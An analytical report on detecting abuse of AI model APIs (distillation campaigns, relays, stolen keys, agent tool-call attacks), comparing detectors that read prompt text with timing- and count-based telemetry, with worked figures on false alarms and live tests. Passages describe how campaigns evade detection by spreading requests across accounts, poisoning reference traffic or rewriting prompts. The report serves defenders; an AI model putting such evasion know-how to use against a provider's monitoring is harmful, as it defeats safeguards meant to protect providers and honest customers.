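If a temporary rate limit prevents 5 units of harm when an alarm is correct and does 1 unit of harm to an honest customer when it is false, the limit is worthwhile when more than 17% of alarms are correct. If a suspension prevents 10 units but does 50 to an honest customer, more than 83% must be correct. With these invented figures, Lee's detector would be accurate enough for rate limits at a base rate of 1% but not at 0.1%, and it would not be accurate enough for suspensions even at 3.22%.

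Closer review does the least harm to customers, but it takes staff time. A service with a million sessions a day and a base rate of 0.01% would get about 10,100 flags a day from the detector in the table. If each flag took five minutes to check, the service would need about 105 reviewers working eight hours a day, and each reviewer would find about one abusive session a day. A provider could instead review only the highest scores, or collect more measurements on the flagged accounts before assigning a reviewer. Reading prompts would make a review more reliable, but it would also expose customers' text, and most of those customers would be honest.

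A rate limit is easy to reverse, and in Lee's simulator it expires by itself. But it slows an honest customer as much as an abuser. Lee's distiller sends about 132 requests a day and the power user, who is honest, sends about 125, so a limit of 60 a day would cut both by roughly half. The distiller could move its remaining requests to another account, but the power user would probably have only one.

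Even blocking single requests can harm legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers can block legitimate requests, and that customers may have to pay for those requests without receiving an answer. If the false-positive rate of under 0.1% mentioned earlier is per request, a coding agent that sends 360 legitimate requests an hour could have one blocked as often as every three hours.

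A session score alone is not enough evidence to suspend a customer, because suspension can stop the customer's business. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous post whose writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said the company trained no models, and suspected that the cause was the automated tests it ran whenever it changed its AI settings. Nobody has verified the story, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. But the explanation is plausible because, as KIberblick points out, such tests automatically send many similar requests and save the answers, as a distiller does.

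Several people who replied to the post suggested that someone had stolen the company's key. If so, suspending the account would punish the victim, while replacing the key would stop the thief and let the company keep working. KIberblick advises customers to use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks. A provider could then restrict the suspicious key without shutting down the customer's product.

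Appeals can correct some mistakes, but they give only a rough idea of how many there are. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700 of those bans, or about 3%. That share is not a false-positive rate, because it leaves out everyone who didn't appeal.

Khilar's detector looks for accounts controlled by the same software. Khilar advises against suspending accounts automatically on timing alone, and recommends using timing to decide which cases to investigate, or to find more accounts once stronger evidence has identified the first few. If honest groups of linked accounts outnumber abusive campaigns ten to one, about nine in ten of the alarms the detector raises without other evidence will be for honest customers, even if it never mistakes unrelated accounts for a group.

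Correct suspensions may also achieve little if the provider makes them one at a time. In Lee's simulator, the remaining accounts of a sophisticated campaign take over the work of suspended ones, up to three times their usual load. If the provider suspends eight of a campaign's 12 accounts, the other four can send as many requests as all 12 did. The simulator ends the campaign at the ninth suspension, when more than 70% of its accounts are suspended, but real operators may continue. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and that they spread their work across several providers. It might therefore be better to watch a flagged account until the provider finds the campaign's other accounts, although the campaign would keep collecting answers in the meantime.

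## How much accuracy is lost when the text is left out?

How much the text contributed to Lee's results is unknown. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on the same sessions with and without the text, but the detectors were meant to find attacks on AI agents rather than abusive customers.

### The same sessions with and without text

Agents call tools such as calendars, file systems and databases. For each call, the agent writes the tool's name and arguments, such as a file path, and the tool returns a response. Zavrak's main dataset contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the arguments, the response or both, for instance by substituting a different file path or reversing the result of a safety check.

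Zavrak tested a neural network on tool calls represented with and without their text. The version without text consisted of the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments with 10,000 possible values. The version with text consisted of embeddings of the arguments and the response. The network reached an AUROC of 0.640 without text and 0.917 with it.

Ensembles of decision trees reached 0.975 on the embeddings. Zavrak didn't run them on the non-text features, so 0.975 can't be compared directly with 0.640. The 0.640 is also imprecise, since it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106.

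The loss would have looked much smaller if Zavrak had divided the data carelessly. The sessions covered 80 tasks, and many sessions shared a task. The next table compares a test on tasks that were absent from the training data with a random division, which lets the same tasks appear in both. (It uses a slightly different network, which scored 0.891 with text. Zavrak's tables give 0.640 without text for both networks.)

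| Features | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, random division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names, hash and response length | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Text embeddings | 0.891 | 0.992 |

With the random division, leaving out the text seems to cost only 0.09. On new tasks it costs 0.25.

Each task uses its own set of tools, so a classifier can identify a task from the tool names. If 98% of the sessions for one task were attacked and only 60% for another, a classifier trained on both can give higher scores to sessions of the first without detecting anything about the attacks themselves. The hash of the arguments probably helps with this too, because it can identify arguments that also appeared in training. Similar arguments have unrelated hashes, so the hash provides no information about a new task.

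### What the comparison leaves open

Zavrak's version without text does not represent content-free telemetry well. It had no timing features, and its only information about token counts came from response length. It also used tool names, which the model writes as part of its output, and a hash derived from text. The 0.640 result therefore does not measure telemetry alone or set an upper limit on how well telemetry can perform.

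The attacks were also unusually hard to detect without text. Replacing one file path with another changes the meaning of a call and may leave everything else the same, whereas distilling a model or flooding a service requires many requests, which changes the request counts.

Part of the advantage of text may be an artefact of which models produced the sessions. The normal sessions came from eight models, while all the attacked ones came from glm-4-flash. A detector that reads the responses could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that the features without text could not identify glm-4-flash, but the text still might. A test on sessions from glm-4-flash alone would have settled the question, but there were too few normal ones.

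Detectors that read the text also missed many attacks. In one run, the network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. On a second dataset, where sessions had a median of two or three tool calls, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.784.

Even the detector with the strongest result would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. This detector, a tree ensemble, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of normal ones, in a dataset where about 86% of sessions were attacked. If only 1% of sessions were attacked, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

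### Removing parts of a log

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how well their detector works when logs lack prompts, tool arguments or timestamps. The detector compares two sessions and estimates whether the same attacker was behind both, not whether either session is abusive. Its AUROC is therefore the chance that a pair from the same campaign scores higher than a pair from two different campaigns.

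The main dataset has 2,000 synthetic sessions, of which 300 belong to 24 campaigns. Park and colleagues measured three kinds of similarity between sessions:

| Evidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Order of tool calls, and which ones failed | 0.784 |
| Writing style of the prompt | 0.707 |
| Number of calls, duration, gaps and data sizes | 0.562 |
| Tool calls and writing style | 0.825 |
| All three, weighted equally | 0.730 |

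Timing, in the third row, is the only measurement that uses no content at all, and it is barely better than guessing. Adding it to the other two with equal weight made the result worse. The best weights the researchers found were 0.6 for tool calls, 0.4 for writing style and zero for timing, which gave 0.818.

They then kept those weights and removed parts of the log. They also ran the test on sessions from LangGraph and OpenClaw, two frameworks for building agents.

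| Removed from the log | Synthetic | LangGraph | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.704 |
| Prompts | 0.784 | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| Tool arguments and responses | 0.819 | 0.666 | 0.653 |
| Half of the tool calls | 0.757 | 0.647 | 0.701 |

Removing the prompts lowered accuracy by 0.03 on the synthetic sessions and by 0.10 to 0.12 on the 120 LangGraph and 48 OpenClaw sessions, where it left little usable information. Those last two tests were small, and the researchers scripted all of their sessions. Removing the timestamps made no difference, but only because the score already didn't use them.

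The zero weight is weak evidence about timing in general. The researchers' software added the delays between calls, using a setting for each invented attacker, so the test measured how recognisable those settings were. Park and colleagues say timing could matter in richer logs that include queues and retries.

On 160 sessions from a public collection, the score was 0.734 without the text and 0.783 with it. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the campaign labels came from folder names rather than from known attackers.

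In one test, including the text lowered accuracy. Park and colleagues generated 120 new sessions in which each attacker used two writing styles and several attackers shared each style. They compared pairs of sessions from one attacker in different styles with pairs from different attackers in the same style. Tool calls alone scored 0.686, while the usual combination of tool calls and writing style scored 0.599. Writing style alone scored 0.271, far worse than guessing, because it matched sessions from different attackers. An attacker could create the same problem for a provider by having a language model rewrite every prompt.

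### A detector that compares windows of text

For distillation, the closest thing to a benchmark is a detector that uses only text, described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026). It collects 1,500 queries at a time, from one account or many, computes an embedding of each, and measures how far the batch as a whole is from ordinary traffic.

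The measure is called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity score for any two queries, which is 1 if their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The detector averages this score over pairs within the new window, over pairs within a reference sample of ordinary queries, and over pairs with one query from each:

discrepancy = average within window + average within reference − 2 × average between them

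If the window and the reference set come from the same source, a query is on average as similar to the other set as to its own, and the discrepancy is about zero. It rises when the window contains many queries about, for example, rare diseases, because those queries resemble one another more than they resemble the reference set.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing ordinary samples with one another and taking the 95th percentile, so they needed no examples of attacks. They tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal ones, such as medical questions generated by an attacker paired with medical questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

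| Share of hostile queries in the window | Windows flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A 95th-percentile threshold would normally flag about 5% of ordinary windows. The rate was probably lower because the threshold came from single comparisons, while the detector averages each window's score over 20 reference samples, which reduces chance variation.

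The steep rise between 5% and 10% follows from the formula. If a share ρ of the window is hostile, then on average

discrepancy of the mixed window = ρ² × discrepancy of a fully hostile window

The discrepancy scales with the square of the hostile share, so a window with 5% hostile queries has 1/400 of the full discrepancy and one with 10% has 1/100. Chance variation shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so larger windows make the discrepancy easier to detect. In tests on five of the pairings, raising the window from 100 queries to 1,500 increased the detection rate at 5% hostile traffic from 1.2% to 74.4%.

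The detector depends on a clean reference sample. When 5% of the reference was hostile, the detector flagged 62.7% of the ordinary windows but only 0.3% of the windows that were also 5% hostile, because those resembled the reference. A distiller could cause this by starting slowly and staying undetected until its queries entered the reference.

### The same detector on real conversations

Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary windows and their reference from the same pool of queries, but a provider has to compare this week's traffic with earlier weeks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, made that comparison with real chatbot conversations. Khilar added 50 invented accounts to each of 24 weeks, with each account sending as many queries as a typical user, and set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of weeks. The actual false alarm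 rate was 11.6% because people's topics changed from week to week.

The detector caught 60% of the campaigns that sent generated maths problems, 32% of those that sent programming problems and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. The invented accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in these tests, a far larger share than a large provider would face.

Khilar's own text detector did better, catching 93% of the maths campaigns with false alarms in 0.7% of cases. But when Khilar simulated honest customers testing a model on a maths exam from three or ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm about 80% of the time, as often as for distillation. The text of the queries reveals a shared topic, which is possible with both exam-takers and distillers, but not what the customer will do with the answers.

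Reading the text may not help at all in detecting a relay. Khilar argues that if relayed requests follow the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' requests, no detector that looks only at queries can tell them apart. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so it is unknown whether real ones match ordinary traffic that closely.

Leaving out the text when detecting distillation means giving up a detector that works well against narrow campaigns but has trouble with broad ones and with legitimate benchmark tests.

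### Could the same test use lengths and gaps?

Maximum mean discrepancy needs only a similarity score between requests, so it can be used without text. A provider could describe each request by its input token count, its output token count and the pause before it, instead of by an embedding.

In the simplest version, two requests have a similarity of 1 if they fall into the same group and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60% of ordinary prompts are short and 40% are long, while 90% of a campaign's prompts are short. The discrepancy of a window that contains only the campaign is

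(0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.18

When 10% of traffic is hostile, the figure falls to 0.0018. A campaign that sends one fixed template would stand out more if the groups were narrower, because many of its prompts would have nearly the same length.

Liu and colleagues didn't test detection without the text, though they list timestamps and account data among the signals that a real service could add. A test on prompt length alone would have been a useful baseline, because some of their pairings combine text from different sources, such as encyclopedia sentences and film reviews, which probably differ in length as well as subject. If length alone had caught most of the attacks, less of the detection accuracy could be attributed to the embeddings.

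On a real service, request lengths and the gaps between requests would probably drift at least as much as topics do. A new coding agent can change the typical prompt length within days, and the mix of people and scripts changes between noon and midnight. One legitimate batch job can also fill a window of 1,500 requests. A provider would have to compare each window with the same hours in recent weeks, and with customers who use the service in similar ways.

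### Harm that depends on meaning

Some requests are harmful only because of what they ask for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to overwrite a company's billing records with random bytes and presents this as routine work. An administrator who was really clearing out an old system might send the same number of requests, with the same length and pace.

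The researchers' detector reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. They split long agent sessions into pieces and had a language model label each piece as harmful or harmless. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a separate set. On new sessions, the activation detector caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

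Activations are computed from the text, so they can't contain more information about it than the text does. The detector's advantage probably comes from its training on more than a million labelled pieces, whereas Kimi K3 had only written instructions. But Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 0.03% of 3,217 honest coding sessions, while the activation detector flagged 0.56%, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions in this test.

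An activation detector adds little computation and doesn't need anyone to read the prompt, but activations depend on what the prompt says, just as the expert counts in RouteScan do. A provider that has promised not to analyse what customers write would break that promise by using such a detector.

Alfano and colleagues didn't test counts or timing, so their study doesn't measure the loss in accuracy. Lengths carry some information about meaning. Pouryousef and colleagues used request traffic alone to sort new prompts into six categories with 51.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They attribute this largely to prompt length, which a user can change without changing what they ask for.

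### Choosing which sessions to read

A provider could use telemetry to pick out a small share of sessions and read only those. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for teams of AI agents, in which a lightweight detector checks every log and a language model examines only the flagged logs.

How well this works depends on the first detector. The next table assumes that the scores of honest and abusive sessions follow bell curves of equal width.

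| AUROC of the telemetry detector | Abuse caught by reading 5% of honest sessions | Honest sessions read to catch 90% of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 13% | 78% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 54% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.975 | 87% | 7% |

Zavrak's test without text had an AUROC of 0.64. At that level, the provider would have to read most of its honest customers' sessions to find most of the abuse. The method starts to be useful at an AUROC of 0.90.

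Suppose a service has a million sessions, 1,000 of them abusive, and a text detector that catches 90% of abusive sessions and flags 0.5% of honest ones. If it reads every session, it finds 900 abusive ones and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so 15% of its flags are correct. Now suppose a telemetry detector with an AUROC of 0.90 first selects 5% of honest sessions and 57% of abusive ones for the text detector to read. The text detector then reads about 50,500 sessions, finds 513 abusive ones and raises about 250 false alarms, so 67% of its flags are correct. About 95% of sessions stay unread, but 387 more abusive sessions are missed than if the text detector read everything.

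This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but an honest company that runs benchmark tests would look unusual to both. If the selected honest sessions were five times as likely as others to mislead the text detector, only 29% of the flags would be correct. Heavy users and companies with automated jobs would also lose the most privacy, and the provider would read the same customers' prompts repeatedly.

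By the time telemetry can flag a session, the service has already answered many of its requests. To check the text, the provider must either keep all text for a while, perhaps an hour, or read only what a flagged account sends next. Reading only later requests is compatible with a contract that forbids storing text, but it misses abuse that has already ended.

### Where text matters most

Detecting harmful requests, jailbreaking and data extraction requires the text or something computed from it. If a telemetry detector did no better than guessing, reading the 5% of sessions it selected would find about 5% of this abuse. Long runs of attempts are a partial exception, since someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks sends many more requests than someone who needs one dangerous answer.

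Text adds little to the detection of flooding, because the harm comes from the load, which token counts measure directly. A provider can limit the load without knowing what the prompts are about. Text may also add little when a key is stolen, since the thief's prompts may be as ordinary as the owner's. If usage suddenly rises, asking the owner is likely to confirm or rule out theft faster than reading prompts, and it doesn't expose anyone's text.

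Selective reading is most promising for detecting agent misuse and bot accounts. Several requests a second, or almost constant gaps between requests, can identify automated accounts. Most of these will be legitimate, so the provider then needs the text to distinguish a developer running a dozen coding agents from an intruder running the same number. Nobody appears to have measured how many sessions a provider would have to read.

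Distillation by direct harvesting also suits this approach, because a provider can select accounts by volume and then check whether their prompts share a template. A reviewer may still not be able to tell a distiller from a company testing a model, so Khilar recommends treating text alarms as leads for human review. Even a lead that covers only a few accounts can be useful, because Khilar found that timing can then help rank the other accounts in the same campaign.

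## What does timing across many accounts reveal?

A campaign that uses hundreds of accounts needs software, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to decide which account sends each request. The dispatcher can be a single line of code that works through a list of keys, or a ready-made router that picks whichever account is least busy. Khilar's detectors use only the time each request arrived and the time its answer ended. They need no text, token counts, payment data or network data.

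### Why accounts in a pool take turns

Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request through one account, waits for the whole answer, and then sends its next request through another. The 40 accounts therefore never have more than eight requests in progress at once, and when a request ends on one account, another soon starts on a different account. Among 40 unrelated customers, the end of one person's request has no effect on when someone else starts.

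Khilar measures this turn-taking with the occupancy ratio, *R*. If *X*ᵢ is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress at a given moment, and *N* is the total for the pool, then

*R* = variance of *N* / sum of the variances of the *X*ᵢ

The smallest possible case has two accounts that are each busy half the time.

| Who uses the two accounts | Requests in progress | Variance of the total | Sum of the two variances | *R* |
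| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker that switches between them | Always 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two independent customers | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two programs that start and stop together | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

For workers that are each busy a share *p* of the time and choose at random among *M* accounts, the ratio is

*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*)

If the eight workers are busy 80% of the time, they have an average of 6.4 requests in progress, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the 40 accounts add up to about 6.27, so *R* is about 0.2, compared with 1 for independent customers. The number of workers cancels out of the ratio, so a low *R* means that the workers are busy and doesn't imply that there are few of them.

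Slow changes in demand can hide turn-taking, because all accounts tend to be busier in the afternoon. Khilar therefore also cuts the record into short blocks, often of 20 seconds, and subtracts each block's average. The block length matters because, if a dispatcher uses each account for a minute before moving on, the accounts look independent over a few seconds and the turn-taking appears only over several minutes.

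A slow server can also hide turn-taking, because it makes everyone's answers take longer at the same time. In one of Khilar's tests, such a slowdown raised *R* to 1.36 for a simulated relay whose true ratio was about 1. Slowdowns only raise the ratio, so they can't make honest customers appear to take turns.

The ratio also rises if the provider sees only part of the pool. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies named in the US advisory sent requests through the providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, aggregators and grey-market proxies. If a provider sees a random half of the 40 accounts, the ratio is (1 − 0.5*p*) / (1 − *p*/*M*), or 0.61. If it sees a fifth of them, the ratio is 0.86, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

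Older detectors mostly looked for accounts or computers that act together. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one operator, and they often respond to a command at the same moment. *Detecting Botnets Through Log Correlation* (Al-Hammadi and Aickelin, 2010) looked for computers whose log files grew at the same time. *Detecting Botnet Activities Based on Abnormal DNS traffic* (2009) describes groups of bots that suddenly appear together in requests for internet addresses, and *Darknet Traffic Analysis A Systematic Literature Review* (2023) also treats coincidence in time as strong evidence. These methods also depend on the choice of time scale. *Review of Peer-to-Peer Botnets and Detection Mechanisms* (2022) names fixed-length time windows as the main drawback of one such detector, BotGAD. Bots that act together have an *R* above 1. A detector of simultaneous activity would miss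 workers who share accounts, because their *R* is below 1.

It is unclear whether Anthropic saw the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign working simultaneously or taking turns. Anthropic describes "synchronized traffic across accounts", which suggests simultaneous activity, but also says the timing suggested "load balancing", which would normally produce turn-taking. It has not published the measurements.

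### The order of the accounts and the number of workers

Many dispatchers use round-robin, which means they work through a list of accounts in order and then start again. If all the workers share one list, the busy accounts are always next to each other on it, and the block of activity moves down the list.

Suppose a pool sends two requests a second through 40 accounts, and each answer takes three seconds. Every account then gets a request every 20 seconds and is busy 15% of the time. The next account on the list starts half a second later, so the two are busy together for 2.5 seconds out of every 20. Their correlation is

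(share of time both are busy − *b*²) / (*b*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of time that each account is busy, here 0.15.

| Places apart on the list | Both busy, out of every 20 s | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 s | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 0.41 |
| 6 to 34 | 0 s | −0.18 |

Real answers vary in length, so Khilar calculates the expected correlations from the durations and delays measured in each pool, without adjusting anything to improve the fit. In a live test, these were typically off by 0.015 to 0.020.

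The provider doesn't have the operator's list, but it can reconstruct the order by placing highly correlated accounts next to each other. The order suggests which account a campaign will use after a ban. Anthropic reports that proxy networks replace banned accounts with new ones, so this could help, but only when the replacement is already on the list.

The wave can also reveal some relays. A relay forwards its customers' requests without waiting for earlier answers to finish, so its accounts don't take turns in the sense that *R* measures. But if it assigns requests to accounts in order, it still produces a wave. Some dispatchers instead give each worker its own place in the list of accounts. This creates no shared wave, but whenever an answer ends on account 7, that worker's next request starts on account 8. This fixed order from one account to the next is a third sign of a shared pool.

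The provider can also use these times to estimate the number of workers. If the pool sends two requests a second and each worker needs four seconds per request, three for the answer and one to save it, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers. The provider can't see the one-second pause directly because it doesn't know which worker sent which request. Khilar estimates the pause from the extra requests that start shortly after answers end.

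In two live tests, 13 of 14 such estimates for constantly busy pools were within 0.4 of the true number of workers. The other estimate was 9.1 for a pool of eight workers that paused for random times. The method is less reliable when its assumptions fail. For example, it gave an estimate of about nine for a pool of six workers that sent every request through two accounts and kept the faster answer.

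### Live tests with predictions fixed beforehand

Khilar tested the detectors on a small Qwen model running on one GPU. The traffic came from simulated human customers, honest batch jobs and pools with various dispatchers, some using common software such as the LiteLLM router. Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and froze each version of the detector before the live run that tested it.

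| Live test | Conditions | Groups classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat | Short answers, light load | 12 of 12 |
| Stress | Realistic answer lengths, server short of memory | 11 of 12 |
| Two copies of the model | A quota for each account, two ways of assigning requests to the copies | 12 of 12 each time |

The groups included ordinary customers, whom the classifier correctly left unlabelled. Its one error was the relay whose *R* rose on the overloaded server. In the last test, the classifier also flagged all five dispatchers that were new to it, although Khilar had predicted a specific label for only two of them.

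The provider's own load balancing didn't create false patterns here, though it might be expected to. Random groups of 40 simulated customers had an average *R* of 1.004 with one way of assigning requests and 0.998 with the other.

Across the experiments, 52 of 68 predictions held. This isn't an accuracy rate, because the predictions ranged from main results to minor details and included a few failures that Khilar expected. Khilar also wrote both the simulated campaigns and the detectors, and fixing predictions in advance can't make up for that if the campaigns are unrealistic.

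An early check on real users showed that false alarms can arise easily. Khilar used 1.96 million requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but had to estimate when each request began because the data lack those times. About 30% of random groups had an *R* below 0.85 in one-hour periods, as if they were taking turns, but almost none did in six-hour periods. The estimated times may have caused some of this, so a fair test needed a log with recorded start and end times.

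### Three hours of production traffic

Nixon and colleagues released a year-long trace from the platform Chutes that includes both times for each request. Khilar took three separate hours from it, used one to develop the detectors, and opened the other two only after finalizing the code.

The trace contains no known campaigns, so Khilar simulated 11 pools, gave them answer durations from the same hour, and mixed them into the real traffic. One pool represents an honest company, and two are designed to leave no pattern. The real traffic is treated as honest, though this is unverified.

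| | Development hour | First test hour | Second test hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active accounts | 3,014 | 1,611 | 3,069 |
| Requests | 881,167 | 669,020 | 643,220 |
| Random groups of lighter accounts left unflagged | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| Random groups of heavier accounts left unflagged | 194 of 200 | 199 of 200 | 192 of 200 |
| Simulated pools classified as expected | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
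| Simulated round-robin pool found among all accounts | No | No | No |
| AUROC when 20% of a pool is known | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

The classifier's results were similar to the live test results, but the classifier only had to classify a group that someone had already picked out. Finding the group among thousands of accounts was much harder.

The search found a group that nobody had planted. In the development hour, 46 real accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a dispatcher had assigned those requests at random, the counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14, but it was about 2. Khilar puts the probability of such even counts under random assignment at about 1 in 10³⁰. The accounts also formed a strong wave, and the classifier labelled them a round-robin relay.

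A second relay, in the second test hour, had 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search missed it. Khilar found it afterwards by searching only the 867 heavier accounts, so this detection is weaker evidence that the method works without hindsight.

Nobody outside the platform knows who runs these relays or whether they break any rules. Their pattern matches a standard setting in open-source gateway software. Another group in the same hour had 16 accounts that each sent 273 requests, all to different models and at the same moments. Someone was probably comparing models, and the classifier correctly labelled the activity as simultaneous rather than turn-taking.

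### Why the blind search failed

A blind search compares every account with every other one. Even unrelated accounts are sometimes busy at the same time, and these coincidences add up when there are thousands of accounts. A longer record helps because chance coincidences average out while the wave remains. The time needed is approximately

*T* = *κ*² × *n* × *τ* / *θ*²

where *n* is the number of accounts searched, *τ* is how long an account's activity tends to persist, and *θ* is the strength of the wave. The constant *κ* allows for the fact that some accounts are much busier than others. Searching twice as many accounts takes twice as long, while a wave twice as strong takes a quarter of the time.

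In simulation *κ* was 1.9, but the real traffic required about 3.2, which makes the search 2.8 times as long. With that value, *τ* of 5.3 seconds and the measured strengths of the two real relays, the formula gives these times:

| Relay | Accounts searched | Predicted time | Found after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46 accounts | 891 heavier ones | 18 min | 20 min |
| 46 accounts | All 3,014 | 59 min | 60 min |
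| 56 accounts | 867 heavier ones | 29 min | 60 min |
| 56 accounts | All 3,069 | 102 min | Not within the hour |

Khilar made this comparison after seeing the results, although the value of 3.2 came from a simulated pool, not from the relays. The simulated round-robin pools had much weaker waves, about 2.7 in strength compared with 6.8 for the first relay. By the same formula, finding one such pool among 3,000 accounts would take about six hours, so an hour of data was far too little. A large provider has many more accounts, and a blind search there would suit only long campaigns.

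The alarm threshold didn't transfer from one hour to another either. Khilar had set it at six standard deviations above chance and expected at most 1% of random groups to exceed it. Among heavier accounts, 2.5% of random groups exceeded it in the development hour, none in the first test hour and 4% in the second.

Some of these alarms were arguably correct. In the development hour, every random group that exceeded the threshold happened to contain several members of the real relay. In the second test hour, however, 4 of the 97 groups with only one or two relay members also exceeded the threshold, and one or two members are too few to explain a strong wave.

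Khilar advises each provider to set the threshold from its own past traffic. This is hard because traffic patterns change. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic on the platform peaks on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and that the mix of models and request types changed over the year. Three hours of traffic is too little to determine how often a threshold needs updating.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

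The results are much better when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar gives every other account three scores. The first is high if the account tends to be busy when the known accounts are idle. The second is high if its requests often start within a second of an answer ending on a known account, or the other way round. The third is high if it is busy at the same time as the known accounts.

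The method chooses among the scores by hiding each known account in turn and checking which score ranks it highest, so it needs no examples of other campaigns. The next table gives results from the live test with 742 accounts, after 20 minutes and with 20% of each pool known. The ranges cover the two ways of assigning requests to copies of the model.

| How the dispatcher chooses an account | AUROC |
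| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.92–0.95 |
| At random, for an honest company with ten accounts | 1.00 |
| By a code computed from the task | 0.94 |
| Two accounts for every request, keeping the faster answer | 0.98 |
| The same account until the service refuses a request | 0.79–0.81 |
| The same account for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| Round-robin | 0.72 |

The first four kinds scored 0.94 to 1.00 on the production trace. One of them is legitimate, so these scores measure how well the method finds accounts that share a dispatcher, not how well it finds abuse. Round-robin pools score poorly because each account is strongly correlated only with its neighbours on the list.

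With an AUROC of 0.95, about 150 of 3,000 unrelated accounts would, on average, rank above a randomly chosen campaign account, which leaves an investigator with a lot to check. The ranking can be more accurate than that average suggests at the top of the list, where an investigator would start. In an earlier live test with about 700 accounts, Khilar took as many accounts from the top as the pool contained. Of these, 72% were correct for a dispatcher that chose at random, 100% for the company, and only 29% for LiteLLM's "least busy" setting. Khilar doesn't report this measure for the production trace.

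The provider needs a reliable way to identify the first accounts. A text-based test in Khilar's companion study flagged only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to the campaign. Starting with 20% of a pool is therefore reasonable if real alarms work as well. However, campaigns made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts in that study. When half of the starting accounts were wrong, the AUROC in the timing tests fell by 0.05 to 0.15.

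Khilar also cites Anthropic's classifier, which has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, as evidence that such alarms are reliable, but 许 reports that rate for a classifier that blocks individual requests. A payment card shared by several fraudulent accounts could be a better starting point.

Text can also help find the remaining accounts. Khilar's companion study started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of the full campaign by comparing prompts. The test was generous because it assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and because it set thresholds using the test data. Timing is more useful when the remaining accounts send different kinds of prompts and share only their software with the known accounts.

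Speed is another advantage. In the live test, the four best-ranked kinds of pool reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.98 after ten minutes. Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, so a provider could look for related accounts before the first ban warns the operator.

### Small experiments on live traffic

Correlation alone can't prove that one account's answer triggered another account's request, but an experiment can provide stronger evidence. Khilar has the provider flip a secret coin for each request and, on heads, delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends a request through another account, that request arrives slightly later after heads than after tails.

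The provider can check the result by reshuffling the coin flips many times and counting how often chance produces an equally large effect. With 1,999 reshuffles, the smallest probability this check can give is 1/2,000. In live tests, several pools that switched accounts after each request reached this limit, while none of 50 groups of simulated human customers in either of two tests had a probability below 1/100.

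The delays averaged about 76 milliseconds over all requests. Most people would hardly notice, but a program that waits for each answer to finish runs slightly slower. Khilar recommends using the test only on accounts already under suspicion. The test is also more fragile than the wave, because the effect is small compared with ordinary variation in a client's pauses.

Quotas allow a similar experiment without added delay. After the service refused a request from one account, another account in the same pool often started within 0.3 seconds, far more than chance would explain. This happened in the three tested pools whose workers switched accounts after a refusal.

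Khilar's companion study proposes a slower version, in which the provider limits suspected accounts during randomly chosen weeks and checks whether their work moves elsewhere. In simulation, this method detected every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged an honest team with automatic backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. A test of twelve weekly periods takes about three months, and the limits slow down any honest customers among the suspected accounts.

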